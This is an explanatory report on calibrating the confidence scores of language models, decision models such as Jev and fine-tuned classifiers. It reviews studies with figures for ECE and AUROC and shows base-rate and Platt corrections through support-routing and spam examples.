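Reinforcement learning can reward a model for stating low confidence only if the model sometimes does so. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses per maths question from three open reasoning models. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 0.5, and wrong answers also had high stated confidence.

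Wang and colleagues show why this habit is hard to change. If the model states the confidence value i with probability πᵢ, and that value earns an average reward of uᵢ, the pressure to state it more often is

πᵢ × (uᵢ − average reward)

Suppose an answer has a 0.3 chance of being right, and the model states a confidence of either 0.95 or 0.30. The Brier penalty is lower for 0.30, on average by 0.65² ≈ 0.42. If the model states 0.30 half the time, the training pressure towards 0.30 is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.42 ≈ 0.11. If it states 0.30 only 1% of the time, the pressure is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.42 ≈ 0.004, about 25 times weaker.

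When Qwen3-8B was trained with RLCR, ECE fell during training but AUROC did not improve. The model's reported confidence mostly moved between a few values, which was enough to bring its average confidence closer to its average accuracy. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard maths set than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. Reinforcement learning did have some benefit for ranking, however, as the trained model's AUROC averaged 0.82 over eight maths sets, compared with 0.72 before training.

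Their remedy, CalibSFT, adds a round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. The original model answers each question 50 times, and the confidence target for each response is the average of the success rate on that question and the response's own correctness (1 or 0). If 30 of the 50 responses are right, the target is (0.6 + 1)/2 = 0.8 for right answers and (0.6 + 0)/2 = 0.3 for wrong ones, so the average target is still 0.6. Because 61% of the raw targets were exactly 0 or 1, the researchers then sample equal numbers of responses for each target value. As in Self-REF, the model learns confidence from all responses but reasoning only from right ones. This addresses both problems in Cacioli's trial, which lacked low targets and risked teaching the model wrong answers.

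| Training of Qwen3-8B | ECE, maths | AUROC, maths | ECE, other topics | AUROC, other topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| CalibSFT alone | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| RLCR alone | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

CalibSFT also improved ECE and AUROC for the other four reinforcement-learning methods in the study, without lowering average accuracy. But all the training used maths questions, and on other topics CalibSFT alone ranked answers worse than the untrained model did. Even the best combination had an ECE of 0.18 on those topics, twice its ECE on maths. *CALIBER* (2026), which trains a model to report one confidence before reasoning and another after, also improved calibration on two unfamiliar question sets, but clear gaps remained.

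### What ten models learned

*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on why trained confidence gets worse on unfamiliar topics. The study trained ten small open models to predict, before answering and without any reasoning, their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic.

For each question, they computed accuracy and consistency from the probabilities that the original model gave the options. Accuracy was the probability of the right option. Consistency was the entropy score that Gabriel and Wang used, 1 − H/ln M, over the question's M options, so it was high when one option had nearly all the probability.

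Consistency and accuracy can differ sharply. If a model gives billing 0.97 and the other three teams 0.01 each, its consistency is 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the message belongs to billing but 0.01 if it belongs to technical.

Yax and colleagues then trained a linear probe on each model's final hidden state, and slightly adjusted the model's weights, to minimise the squared error between the probe's prediction and the model's accuracy. They never trained on consistency. They kept whole topics out of training, so a model might be trained on questions about anatomy and surgery and tested on ophthalmology. The models' stated confidence before training had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy, compared with 0.73 for the probe's prediction after training. Some of that gain may come from using a probe instead of asking the model for a number.

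On medical questions, the confidence Qwen3.5-9B was trained to report correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). It was about right where the model usually chose the correct option. But it was far too high on many questions where the model almost always chose the same wrong option, and it never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing. On arithmetic, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

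The likely reason is how close the test questions were to the training questions. The arithmetic test consisted of multiplication by one-digit numbers, and the training set had one-digit addition and subtraction as well as multiplication by longer numbers. The medical test covered new subjects. Several further results support this explanation:

- Models trained on arithmetic followed accuracy on arithmetic but switched to consistency on science and medicine.
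- Across more than 38,000 test questions, the further a question was from its nearest training questions, the closer the prediction was to consistency instead of accuracy (a correlation of 0.49).
- During training on science and medicine, the models first learned to follow consistency. They later learned their accuracy on the training questions almost perfectly, but this didn't carry over to the test topics.

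Yax and colleagues repeated the experiment with the probe in the middle of the network, to check whether it had picked up consistency only because it sat next to the output, where the option probabilities are easy to read. On science and medicine, the predictions followed consistency just as closely, so the information is already present by the middle of the network. The advantage for accuracy on arithmetic mostly disappeared.

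They interpret this to mean that the models learned to estimate how settled their answer is, which works for any question, and to predict their accuracy from the kind of question, which an outside observer could also do. The study covers only small models and doesn't test confidence stated after an answer or after reasoning. Still, this interpretation fits the weaker results on unfamiliar topics in the reward studies. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* also found that probes trained in one domain gave inconsistent gains in others.

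### Errors the model makes every time

Successful training can still produce confidence scores that follow the model's consistency. Suppose the model is equally consistent in its choice of team for each of 1,000 messages, and 850 of the choices are right. If nothing inside the model distinguishes the 150 errors from the right answers, the prediction with the lowest squared error is 0.85 for all 1,000 messages. That score is calibrated, but no threshold can separate the errors from the right answers.

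The score is also calibrated only for that mix of messages. If the company launches a new product and only 600 of 1,000 equally settled choices are right, the score may well stay near 0.85. With a review cost of $1 and an error cost of $5, the threshold is 0.80, so the desk would act on all 1,000 choices. Errors would then cost an average of $2 per choice, twice the cost of a review.

A large share of a model's errors may be consistent, meaning that the model gives the same wrong answer when sampled again. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models 100 trivia questions and sampled three more answers to each. All the samples matched the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. These counts are too small for a reliable rate, but a score based on consistency can't be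 expected to catch errors like these.

As with a probe, labelled examples of the same kind of error can help. But once someone has noticed the pattern, explaining it in the prompt is simpler. Training is more useful for patterns in the records that nobody has noticed.

For messages unlike the training data, an operator who can read token probabilities may gain little from this kind of training. Consistency, as Yax and colleagues define it, is calculated from the probabilities of the options, in the same call that produces the answer. Their trained models could no longer answer questions, so the trained score requires a second run. Training is more useful when the provider hides the probabilities or when written reasoning pushes them all close to 1.

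An operator who trains a model should test it on whole topics or products left out of training. A random split puts near-copies of the same message in both the training and test sets, which makes the confidence scores look more reliable than they will be on new topics or products.

A model's confidence may also need retraining when the model changes. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) trained a separate calibrator on a model at one stage of its training and applied it to other stages. AUROC stayed between 0.87 and 0.89 and ECE between 0.09 and 0.12, but the calibrator's benefits were less consistent on models that had gone through many steps of RLCR. The scores may therefore remain usable after a small update, but the operator should recheck them on labelled cases.

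## Are the probabilities of decision models calibrated?

If a decision model's probabilities were calibrated on every task, a support desk could compare each score with its cost threshold without labelling any messages first. When TypeSafe released Jev in September 2026, its founder promised something close to this by saying that every answer would come with calibrated probabilities (Almeida, 2026, *Introducing System One Models and Jev*). Outside tests have since found good calibration on some tasks and poor calibration on others, and there is a mathematical reason to expect this from any such model.

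Competitors followed within weeks. In October, OpenAI released its Decisions API, which is built on its low-cost model GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) advertises answers up to ten times faster than Luna's through the general interface. Perplexity's Decider and Cloudflare's Clef have public weights, so operators can run them on their own hardware. *LLM-as-Jev* (Li and Wagle, 2026) counted over 60 community-built versions on JevBench, a public leaderboard for these models.

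### What goes in and what comes out

A request contains a context, which TypeSafe calls the state, and one or more questions with fixed sets of answers. For the payout message, the state would be the message plus anything else that helps, such as the customer's account type. TypeSafe's *Introduction* describes three types of question:

- **Choice** picks one option from a list. "Which team should handle this?" returns a team and a probability for each of billing, technical, account and sales.
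- **Score** places the state on a scale with worded levels. "How urgent is this?" returns a probability for each level and their weighted average.
- **Noul** is a yes/no question. "The customer wants a refund" returns only the probability of yes.

Willison (2026) notes in *Release* that OpenAI's version offers the same three types and also accepts images. One request can hold up to 400 questions, according to *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026).

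Jev evaluates each question separately, without using its answers to the others. The probabilities for a Choice question cover only the options in the request, so they add up to 1 even if no option fits. A desk that sometimes gets messages for none of its four teams should therefore add an option such as "none of these".

Choice and Score answers also carry the separate "confidence" value mentioned earlier. *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026) gives its formula for a Choice question with K options, where p is the highest probability:

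confidence = (p − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

With four teams, a probability of 0.85 gives a confidence of 0.80, while with two options the same confidence requires a probability of 0.90. The cost threshold 1 − R/E applies to the probability, not the confidence.

Both companies charge only for input. Jev costs $0.042 per million tokens and the Decisions API $0.10, so a 400-token request costs about $0.00002 or $0.00004. A $1 review costs as much as about 60,000 such requests to Jev, so the price of the model hardly matters compared with the cost of reviews and errors.

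Jev isn't always the cheapest option, though. *JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe, 2026) compared it with GPT-6 Luna, accessed through OpenAI's general interface, on seven political science tasks. Jev cost between $0.012 and $0.027 per 1,000 decisions. Luna was cheaper on six of the seven tasks at OpenAI's discounted rate for jobs that can wait up to a day, but Jev was cheaper on six at the standard rate, which a live support desk would pay. Jev's clearest advantage was speed, with a median of 0.09 to 0.27 seconds per decision, compared with 0.75 to 1.04 for Luna.

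### What TypeSafe has disclosed

TypeSafe has published Jev's interface, price and response times, but not its architecture, training data or reward. Almeida describes a new architecture, a "parallel sampler" that produces all the answers at once, and reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions (RLCD). RLCD is supposed to optimise for "epistemically honest probabilities". The name suggests a reward built on a proper scoring rule, like the Brier penalty in RLCR, but that is a guess.

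It is also unclear what kind of model Jev is. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) quotes TypeSafe as saying that it is "neither small nor an LLM", while *Releasing the Inner Jev* (Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) describes it as a language model with a classification head. Nobody outside the company can check which description is right.

Almeida also writes that Jev can't hallucinate, which is true only in the sense that it can't return an answer outside the list. It can still pick the wrong team and give that choice a probability of 0.97.

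Outsiders can learn more by sending requests to Jev and studying the replies. The table compares TypeSafe's account with response times measured by Denney and DiGiuseppe and, in the next two rows, with measurements from papers that Tang and Zheng reviewed.

| Property | TypeSafe's account | Outside measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | 0.07 to 0.5 seconds | 0.09 to 0.27 seconds, sending one request at a time |
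| Asking more questions | Barely changes the response time | 1.15 seconds for one question, 1.22 for 17 |
| Consistency | Similar answers for similar inputs | Up to 1.33% of decisions changed between identical runs |
| Architecture and training | New architecture, trained with RLCD | Can't be tested from outside |

Outside tests also found that Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals, which matters for operators who need very high thresholds. For example, if an error costs 500 times as much as a review, the threshold is 0.998, but Jev's scores jump from 0.99 to 1.00.

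The form of the question also affects the scores. In one study that Tang and Zheng reviewed, asking a separate Noul question about each option and rescaling the answers gave much better calibration than a single Choice question. In another, swapping the names "yes" and "no" while leaving their definitions in place lowered AUROC from 0.815 to 0.581, so Jev relied heavily on the names even when the definitions contradicted them. The earlier advice to retest the scores after any prompt change therefore also applies to changes in the question type and the option names.

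Because Jev judges questions in isolation, its answers to related questions can also contradict each other. The probability that a number exceeds 20 should never be higher than the probability that it exceeds 10. In an exploratory experiment, Jev's answers broke this rule in 25 of 48 groups of such questions.

### Ordinary language models can do the same job

Two papers from October 2026 show that an open-weight language model can work as a decision model without a new architecture. Both renormalise the model's token probabilities over the allowed answers. Geuter and colleagues label the options A, B, C and so on, so one pass through the model gives the probability of every option.

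Li and Wagle number the options and start the model's reply with "Best answer: [". The score for option 12 is the probability that the model continues with "12]", rescaled so that all the scores add up to 1. The closing bracket distinguishes option 1 from option 12. This takes a few more short steps than reading the probabilities of letter labels, but it works with any number of options, including 77 types of banking request.

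Geuter and colleagues compared their models with Jev on OpenDecisions, a set of 2,352 questions they built to resemble JevBench. The combined score on OpenDecisions, out of 100, averages a calibration score and an accuracy score corrected for guessing. They also used seven public datasets, six of which have labels suitable for measuring ECE.

| Model | OpenDecisions | Accuracy, public sets | ECE, public sets |
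|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 80.1 | 88.0% | 0.066 |
| Gemma 4 31B, not fine-tuned | 79.6 | 88.4% | 0.077 |
| Gemma 4 31B, fine-tuned | 89.0 | 88.2% | 0.062 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, not fine-tuned | 79.0 | 88.3% | 0.052 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, fine-tuned | 86.8 | 89.4% | 0.064 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, not fine-tuned | 63.6 | 76.8% | 0.094 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned | 79.3 | 85.0% | 0.071 |

Without fine-tuning, the two large models were about as good as Jev. But Gemma's raw probabilities were badly overconfident, and it scored only 72.9 on OpenDecisions before temperature scaling. The fitted temperature for yes/no questions was 7.2, which turns a raw probability of 0.999 into 0.72. The researchers fitted one temperature per question type on labelled questions from other tasks. An operator could therefore reuse these temperatures without labelling anything, but they may not suit the new task.

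Fine-tuning raised Gemma's score on OpenDecisions by more than nine points but barely changed its accuracy on the public sets. One likely reason is that about a tenth of the training questions were generated by the same code as part of OpenDecisions, using new random seeds. Fine-tuned Gemma also beat Jev on the JevBench leaderboard, by 85.9 to 77.1, although it reasoned in writing on a few of those questions. On six benchmarks that mostly test general knowledge, Jev was 3.3 points more accurate.

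The serving code for Geuter and colleagues' released models moves any yes/no probability between 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.199 or 0.801, whichever is nearer. An answer with a probability of 0.55 therefore comes out as 0.801 and would pass a threshold of 0.80. This adjustment may suit JevBench, which treats yes/no answers with mid-range probabilities as abstentions, but it removes the information a router needs about uncertain cases. Operators who use these models for routing should remove the adjustment.

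Li and Wagle worked with smaller models. Without fine-tuning or temperature scaling, Qwen3.5-4B answered 81.4% of JevBench's 231 public questions correctly, with an ECE of 0.057. Their best fine-tuned version reached 84.0%, with an ECE of 0.050. The difference in ECE means little, because with so few questions even a perfectly calibrated model could have an ECE of several hundredths. The much smaller Qwen3-0.6B had an ECE of 0.278 before fine-tuning and about 0.12 afterwards.

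Training a model on one narrow task can make it less accurate and less well calibrated on others. When Li and Wagle trained the four-billion-parameter model only to recognise what users wanted, its accuracy on the banking requests rose by 7.7 points, but its accuracy on JevBench fell by 6.5 points and its ECE rose from 0.057 to 0.134. A model that a support desk fine-tunes on its own routing records may therefore not give usable probabilities for other questions, such as whether to issue a refund.

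These results suggest that RLCD isn't necessary for calibration as good as Jev's. RLCD may still contribute to it, but nobody outside TypeSafe can check by comparing Jev with a version trained differently. The closest comparison in Tang and Zheng's review used an open four-billion-parameter model. The researchers trained one version to generate its answer, taking its confidence from the token probabilities, and another with a dedicated decision readout. The first had an AUROC of 0.950 and the second 0.972, and both had an ECE of 0.050 after temperature scaling.

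### Relevance scores against human judgments

*Beyond Ranking* (Zhuang, Ma et al., 2026) tested whether Jev's probabilities match the judgments of trained assessors. The test used 2,786 pairs of search queries and passages from TREC, a long-running evaluation programme for search engines. The assessors had graded each passage from 0 to 3, and grades 2 and 3 counted as relevant. Jev was given the same four grades with their official definitions, and its probabilities for grades 2 and 3 were added to give the probability that a passage was relevant.

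Only 66% of the pairs to which Jev gave a probability above 0.9 were relevant. Suppose an error costs $10 and a review costs $1, so an operator acts without review on scores above 0.9. With a 34% error rate, this costs an average of $3.40 per case, more than three times the cost of a review.

The most extreme scores were also unreliable. Jev returned exactly 0 or 1 for 1,006 pairs, and 158 of these (16%) were wrong. Log loss is infinite for a wrong answer given with certainty, so Zhuang and colleagues replaced 0 with 0.000001 and 1 with 0.999999. Each of the 158 errors then has a loss of 13.8, and together they contribute about 0.78 to Jev's average log loss of 1.315. Rounding probably explains some of this, because a true output of 0.004 becomes 0, but it can't fully explain an error rate of 16%.

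Zhuang and colleagues then tried Platt scaling, a form of recalibration with two fitted parameters:

log-odds of new score = a × (log-odds of old score) + b

The log-odds of p are ln(p / (1 − p)). The parameter a scales the scores, and b shifts them all up or down. They fitted a and b on 2,257 pairs from TREC 2019 and applied them to the 2021 pairs, which had new queries and a new passage collection. FLAN-UL2, in the last row, is an older open language model.

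| Model | ECE, raw | ECE, recalibrated | Brier, raw | Brier, recalibrated | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.211 | 0.100 | 0.213 | 0.147 | 0.861 |
| Decider, 27B | 0.212 | 0.094 | 0.192 | 0.144 | 0.878 |
| Clef-flash, 9B | 0.212 | 0.115 | 0.202 | 0.172 | 0.836 |
| FLAN-UL2 | 0.248 | 0.124 | 0.237 | 0.171 | 0.831 |

The three decision models had almost the same raw ECE, only slightly lower than FLAN-UL2's. Jev and Decider had the best AUROC, which here measures how well the scores rank relevant passages above irrelevant ones. Recalibration halved both models' ECE, so most of the error was in the scale of the scores.

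Recalibration also removed most of the effect of the question's wording. Across eight versions of the question, Jev's raw Brier score ranged from 0.196 to 0.322. After separate recalibration for each version, no score was more than 0.009 above the 0.147 in the table. An operator can therefore choose whatever wording is convenient, provided the recalibration uses the same wording.

Jev had the assessors' definitions, including a reminder that a passage on the right topic doesn't count unless it answers the query. The test could still seem unfair to Jev, because relevance is a matter of judgment and the assessors may have applied an unusual standard. But routing usually involves the same difficulty. Which messages belong to billing depends partly on how one company divides up its work, and a general model can only approximate that division from the descriptions of the teams.

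### Seven political science studies

Denney and DiGiuseppe reran seven published studies in which language models labelled or ranked political material, such as tweets about content moderation and reports of terrorist attacks. They compared Jev with GPT-6 Luna and the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B, and counted an answer as right if it agreed with human coders. For Luna and Qwen, they mostly used token probabilities without written reasoning.

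Accuracy varied by task. Luna classified 84.2% of one set of tweets correctly, compared with 79.6% for Qwen and 76.2% for Jev. In sorting terrorist attacks into nine types, Jev was slightly ahead at 71.5%, followed by Luna at 70.9% and Qwen at 68.0%.

Jev was better calibrated than Luna on all eight tasks where the researchers compared the two models' answers to a single request. It was also better at ranking right answers above wrong ones on seven of them. Luna's token probabilities were often extreme. When the models judged which of two European parties was further to the right, 74% of Luna's probabilities were below 0.01 or above 0.99, compared with 18% for Jev and 16% for Qwen.

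So TypeSafe's claim to be better calibrated than a typical commercial model is supported in this comparison, but the result depends on how the operator asks for the probabilities. On the terrorist attacks, Luna had a lower ECE than Jev when it wrote its probabilities in its reply instead. On pairs of survey answers, Jev's advantage disappeared when the researchers averaged each model's probabilities over both orders of the pair.

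Jev was not consistently better calibrated than Qwen. Qwen was better calibrated on the four tasks that compared two texts, and Jev on three of the four that assigned labels. Support routing is closer to assigning labels, which slightly favours Jev. But the differences were small, and an operator who can run Qwen has access to its full token probabilities.

OpenAI's Decisions API might perform quite differently from Luna, since OpenAI built it specifically to return probabilities. It separated failures from successes best among the six decision models Saha tested on 100 conversation logs. The sample was small, and the result covers only ranking, so it doesn't show whether a score of 0.9 means a 90% probability.

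### What the first 28 papers found

Tang and Zheng reviewed 28 papers that appeared between 19 and 24 September 2026, of which 22 evaluated Jev. They found that its probabilities often ranked cases usefully but their calibration depended on the task. On one test of whether and how to call software tools, its wrong answers had an average confidence of 0.778. On a task about judging empathy, Jev was highly confident but hardly more accurate than always giving the most common label. In a study of social science annotation, its probabilities were better calibrated than the stated confidence of most language models, but less well calibrated than that of the best three.

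One study used Jev to detect misbehaviour by AI systems on several benchmarks. Jev's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.047 across all the cases pooled, but the median ECE was 0.168 when each benchmark was measured separately. Jev's average probability didn't match the share of failures in each benchmark, and these mismatches partly cancelled out when the cases were pooled.

Combining benchmarks can hide calibration errors. Suppose 10% of the cases in one benchmark are failures and 50% in another of equal size, and a model gives every case a failure probability of 0.30. ECE is zero on the combined data, where 30% of cases are failures, but 0.20 on each benchmark separately. An operator routes only its own messages, so a low ECE across many combined tasks is weak evidence that the calibration error on those messages will be low.

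This evidence was gathered in the first nine days after Jev's release, and its quality varied. Twelve of the 27 papers that evaluated a model gave no confidence intervals or significance tests for their main results. The later tests by Geuter, Zhuang and Denney and their co-authors also used version 1.13. *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* used version 1.14, which may behave differently.

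Even among the later tests, Jev's ECE ranged from 0.066 on Geuter and colleagues' public datasets to 0.211 on relevance. The raw probabilities might be calibrated well enough for a new task, but only testing them on that task would show whether they are.

### Why one model can't be calibrated for everyone

*Jev can't be calibrated* (Molas, 2026) argues that better training can't make Jev's probabilities calibrated, because calibration depends on the data as well as the model. Two companies can define spam in the same way but receive different amounts of it. If both send Jev the same email and question, they get the same probability, which can't be right for both.

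Suppose two companies use a spam filter that, at both, gives a score of 0.7 to 14% of spam and 6% of legitimate mail. At the first company, 500 of every 1,000 emails are spam, so 70 spam emails and 30 legitimate ones get a score of 0.7. Of these 100 emails, 70% are spam, so the score is perfectly calibrated at this company.

At the second company, 5% of the mail is spam. Out of 1,000 emails, 50 are spam and 950 are legitimate, so 7 spam emails and 57 legitimate ones get a score of 0.7. Of those 64 emails, 7 are spam, or about 11%.

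Bayes' rule gives the general formula. If the odds of p are p / (1 − p), then

correct odds = odds of the score × (odds of spam at the new company / odds of spam where the score is calibrated)

A score of 0.7 corresponds to odds of 7/3. The odds of spam are 1 at the first company and 1/19 at the second, so the correct odds at the second company are 7/57, a probability of 0.11. Similarly, a score of 0.90 should be 0.32, and a score of 0.99 should be 0.84. If the second company wants to delete only emails with at least a 90% chance of being spam, it needs a minimum score of about 0.994. With Jev's rounding, it can delete only the emails with a score of 1.00.

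The same thing can happen at the support desk. Suppose the 0.97 for the payout message is right for companies where billing and technical messages are equally common, and that the other 0.03 belongs to technical. If technical messages are ten times as common as billing messages at this company, the chance that the payout message belongs to billing is

0.97 / (0.97 + 10 × 0.03) = 0.76

With a threshold of 0.95, the desk should send the message to a person, even though the score says 0.97.

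The calculation assumes that the companies differ only in their proportion of spam, and that spam and legitimate mail each look the same at both. Their content would differ too, which could make the error larger or smaller. Differences in base rates also matter much less for easy cases. A score of 0.9999 at the first company should still be 0.998 at the second, so a model that separates the classes almost perfectly will be nearly calibrated for everyone. Miscalibration from base rates is mainly a problem for ambiguous messages, which are also the hardest to route.

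### Can the request include the base rate?

Molas's argument assumes that both companies send the same request. If the second company added a line such as "About 5% of the mail to this address is spam," the requests would differ, and a model could give each company the right probability. So the argument shows that the operator has to supply information about its data, but it doesn't rule out a fixed model that is calibrated for everyone.

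There seems to be no published test of whether Jev would use that information correctly. Molas cites posts in which Jev gave a probability of 0.92 that a fair coin would land heads. This is a bad sign because the correct probability was in the request, although a few posts about coins aren't strong evidence about spam. However, Jev's raw relevance scores had a lower Brier score with the assessors' detailed question (0.213) than with a simple two-level one (0.322). Instructions can therefore improve the scores, but those instructions described what counted as relevant, not how common it was.

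Labelled examples in the prompt can also convey a base rate. Language models tend to favour labels that are frequent among the examples, as Zhao and colleagues found with GPT-3. This biases the scores if the examples are unrepresentative, but it would shift them in the right direction if the examples had the same mix of labels as the operator's data. However, there's no reason to expect the shift to be the right size.

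An operator could test whether a model uses a stated base rate correctly by sending it the same few hundred emails twice, once with a line saying that 50% of the mail is spam and once with a line saying 5%. If the model applies Bayes' rule, an email that scores 0.70 in the first run should score about 0.11 in the second, and one that scores 0.90 should score about 0.32. The test needs no labels. It can show that a model ignores or misuses the base rate, but a model that passes may still be miscalibrated for other reasons.

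Doing the arithmetic in code is more dependable than asking the model to do it. TypeSafe hasn't published the mix of cases for which Jev's scores are calibrated, and there may not be one, so the operator can't apply the formula directly. An operator that knows its own base rate can instead multiply the odds of every score by one constant, chosen so that the average corrected score equals that rate. Scores of exactly 0 or 1 wouldn't change, because their odds are zero or infinite, so the operator should first replace them with values such as 0.005 and 0.995.

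This corrects only for the mix of cases. If the scores are also too extreme, as Jev's were for relevance, the operator needs Platt scaling, which fits a scale factor as well as a shift. Molas estimates that a few hundred labelled examples can be enough.

The fitted correction depends on the data used to fit it. Zhuang and colleagues applied the correction fitted on the 2019 web searches to four other collections, including news articles and research on COVID-19. Jev's average log loss improved from 1.044 to 0.654, but its average ECE worsened from 0.175 to 0.206. Recalibration reduced extreme errors but moved the scores further from the true frequencies on average.

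## Are a trained classifier's probabilities more reliable?

The support desk could train a classifier on its old messages instead of using a language model. On new messages that resemble the old ones, the classifier's probabilities will usually be closer to the true frequencies than the scores of a language model that has seen no labelled examples. Most of this advantage seems to come from the labels, though, and the scores of a language model given the same labels can be nearly as close.

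### Why log loss gives calibrated probabilities

Developers usually start from a small pretrained model such as BERT, which Google released in 2018. BERT has about 110 million parameters and processes text but does not generate it. Developers add a layer that computes one logit per team, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities. They then fine-tune the model by adjusting its weights to lower the average log loss on the labelled messages.

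Suppose there are 100 training messages that the classifier cannot distinguish, and billing handled 70 of them. The classifier has to give all 100 the same probability p of belonging to billing, so its average log loss on them is −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p). This is 0.93 at p = 0.95 and 0.61 at p = 0.70, which is the lowest possible value because log loss is a proper scoring rule.

Log loss also teaches the classifier the base rates. The slope of the loss with respect to billing's logit is p − y, where y is 1 if billing handled the message and 0 otherwise. The last layer contains a constant that raises or lowers billing's logit for every message at once, and training moves that constant until the slopes cancel out:

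Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ) = 0

If billing handled 20% of the training messages, the trained classifier's average probability for billing is also 20%. A decision model like Jev has no step that matches its average probabilities to the training data in this way, which is why Molas argued that its operator has to supply the base rate.

### Why large networks overshoot

A large network can tell its training messages apart, so it never has to give 100 of them the same probability. It can learn the right team for each one, and the loss is then lowest when it gives that team a probability of 1. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) explains that once a network classifies nearly all its training cases correctly, it can still lower the loss by becoming more confident.

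The table shows what happens to a classifier that labels every training message correctly but only 90% of new ones, if it assigns the same confidence to every message.

| Confidence | Log loss, training messages | Log loss, new messages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.325 |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 0.346 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.470 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.692 |

Training moves the classifier toward the later rows of the table, although the first row is best for new messages. Accuracy is the same in every row, so a developer who checks only accuracy won't notice this shift.

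Neural networks became worse calibrated as they grew larger. Guo and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, which found that the neural networks of the time were typically well calibrated on yes/no tasks. In 2017, Guo and colleagues compared a 5-layer network with a 110-layer one on small photographs in 100 classes. The small network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The large one was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Deeper and wider networks were worse calibrated, as were networks trained with a weaker penalty on large weights, though the researchers don't claim to have shown that these factors cause poor calibration.

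They also found a reason developers let this happen. Late in the training of a 110-layer network, log loss on the test photographs was rising while the error rate was still falling, from 29% to 27%. The network was picking the right class more often, but its probabilities were becoming less reliable. Nakkiran and colleagues use this to explain why the pretrained language models they tested were all calibrated when classifiers often aren't. Developers of language models stop training before the loss on held-out text rises, whereas developers of classifiers watch the error rate and continue training. An operator can avoid much of this miscalibration by keeping the version of the classifier with the lowest log loss on held-out messages, even if a later version is slightly more accurate.

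However, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues found in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) that the newest image classifiers were among the best calibrated. Neither model size nor the amount of pretraining fully explained the differences in calibration between models.

### How well calibrated text classifiers are

Pretrained text classifiers are mostly free of the severe overconfidence seen in 2017. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa (a version of BERT with more pretraining) on three tasks: whether one sentence implies another, whether two questions mean the same, and which continuation of a scene makes sense. On test data from the same source as the training data, the two models had an ECE between 0.018 and 0.027. A network with 4 million parameters and no pretraining had an ECE between 0.013 and 0.070,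 and it was less accurate on all three tasks.

Temperature scaling easily removed the little overconfidence that remained. The best temperatures were between 0.99 and 1.39, whereas Geuter and colleagues found that Gemma 4 31B needed 7.2 for yes/no questions. On data from other sources, however, the ECE before scaling rose as high as 0.126.

Developers can also worsen calibration by changing the training target. Desai and Durrett tried label smoothing, which trains the model towards a probability of 0.9 for the right class instead of 1. This made the models underconfident on familiar data, with an ECE of 0.061 to 0.100, but improved calibration on most of the unfamiliar data.

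*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching* (Kamsteeg, Cardenas-Cartagena et al., 2025) measures the calibration of RoBERTa models fine-tuned to decide whether two database records describe the same product, song, article or company. The average expected calibration error (ECE) over five runs ranged from 0.004 to 0.055 across six datasets. Despite its title, the paper tested no prompted language model, so it can't show whether RoBERTa is better calibrated than one.

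More labels didn't guarantee a lower ECE. The company dataset had the most training pairs (67,596) but the highest ECE. It was also the hardest dataset, with an F1 score of 83 out of 100. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted matches that are real) and recall (the share of real matches that the model finds). For every dataset, the researchers kept the version of the model with the best F1 on held-out data, which is the practice that Nakkiran and colleagues blame for overconfidence.

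A low ECE can also be misleading when most cases are easy. In one product dataset, only 11% of pairs match, and the ECE was 0.019. If all the miscalibration were in the matching pairs, the gap between confidence and accuracy for those pairs would average about 0.18. An operator who merges records automatically cares most about those pairs.

### A direct comparison on news articles

*How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack* (Henning, Hofmann et al., 2026) introduces a measure designed to avoid this problem and uses it to compare fine-tuned classifiers with prompted language models. The main task was to assign Reuters news articles to any of 103 topics. For each topic, the measure puts the articles that a system assigned to it and those that it didn't into separate bins, then averages the gaps between confidence and frequency, weighting each bin equally. This prevents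 the many articles that obviously don't belong to a topic from dominating the result, but the figures aren't comparable with ordinary ECE.

They tested two language models on the task, first with no examples and then with up to 30 similar articles and their topics in the prompt. The table shows results on 5,000 test articles. Macro-F1 is the average of the topics' F1 scores, so rare topics count as much as common ones.

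| System | Labelled examples | Macro-F1 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, log loss | In training | 66.4 | 0.079 |
| BERT, focal loss | In training | 67.1 | 0.067 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, stated confidence | None | 46.1 | 0.197 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, token probability | None | 42.8 | 0.220 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, stated confidence | In the prompt | 62.5 | 0.085 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, token probability | In the prompt | 62.5 | 0.080 |
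| Qwen2.5 72B, stated confidence | None | 38.5 | 0.283 |
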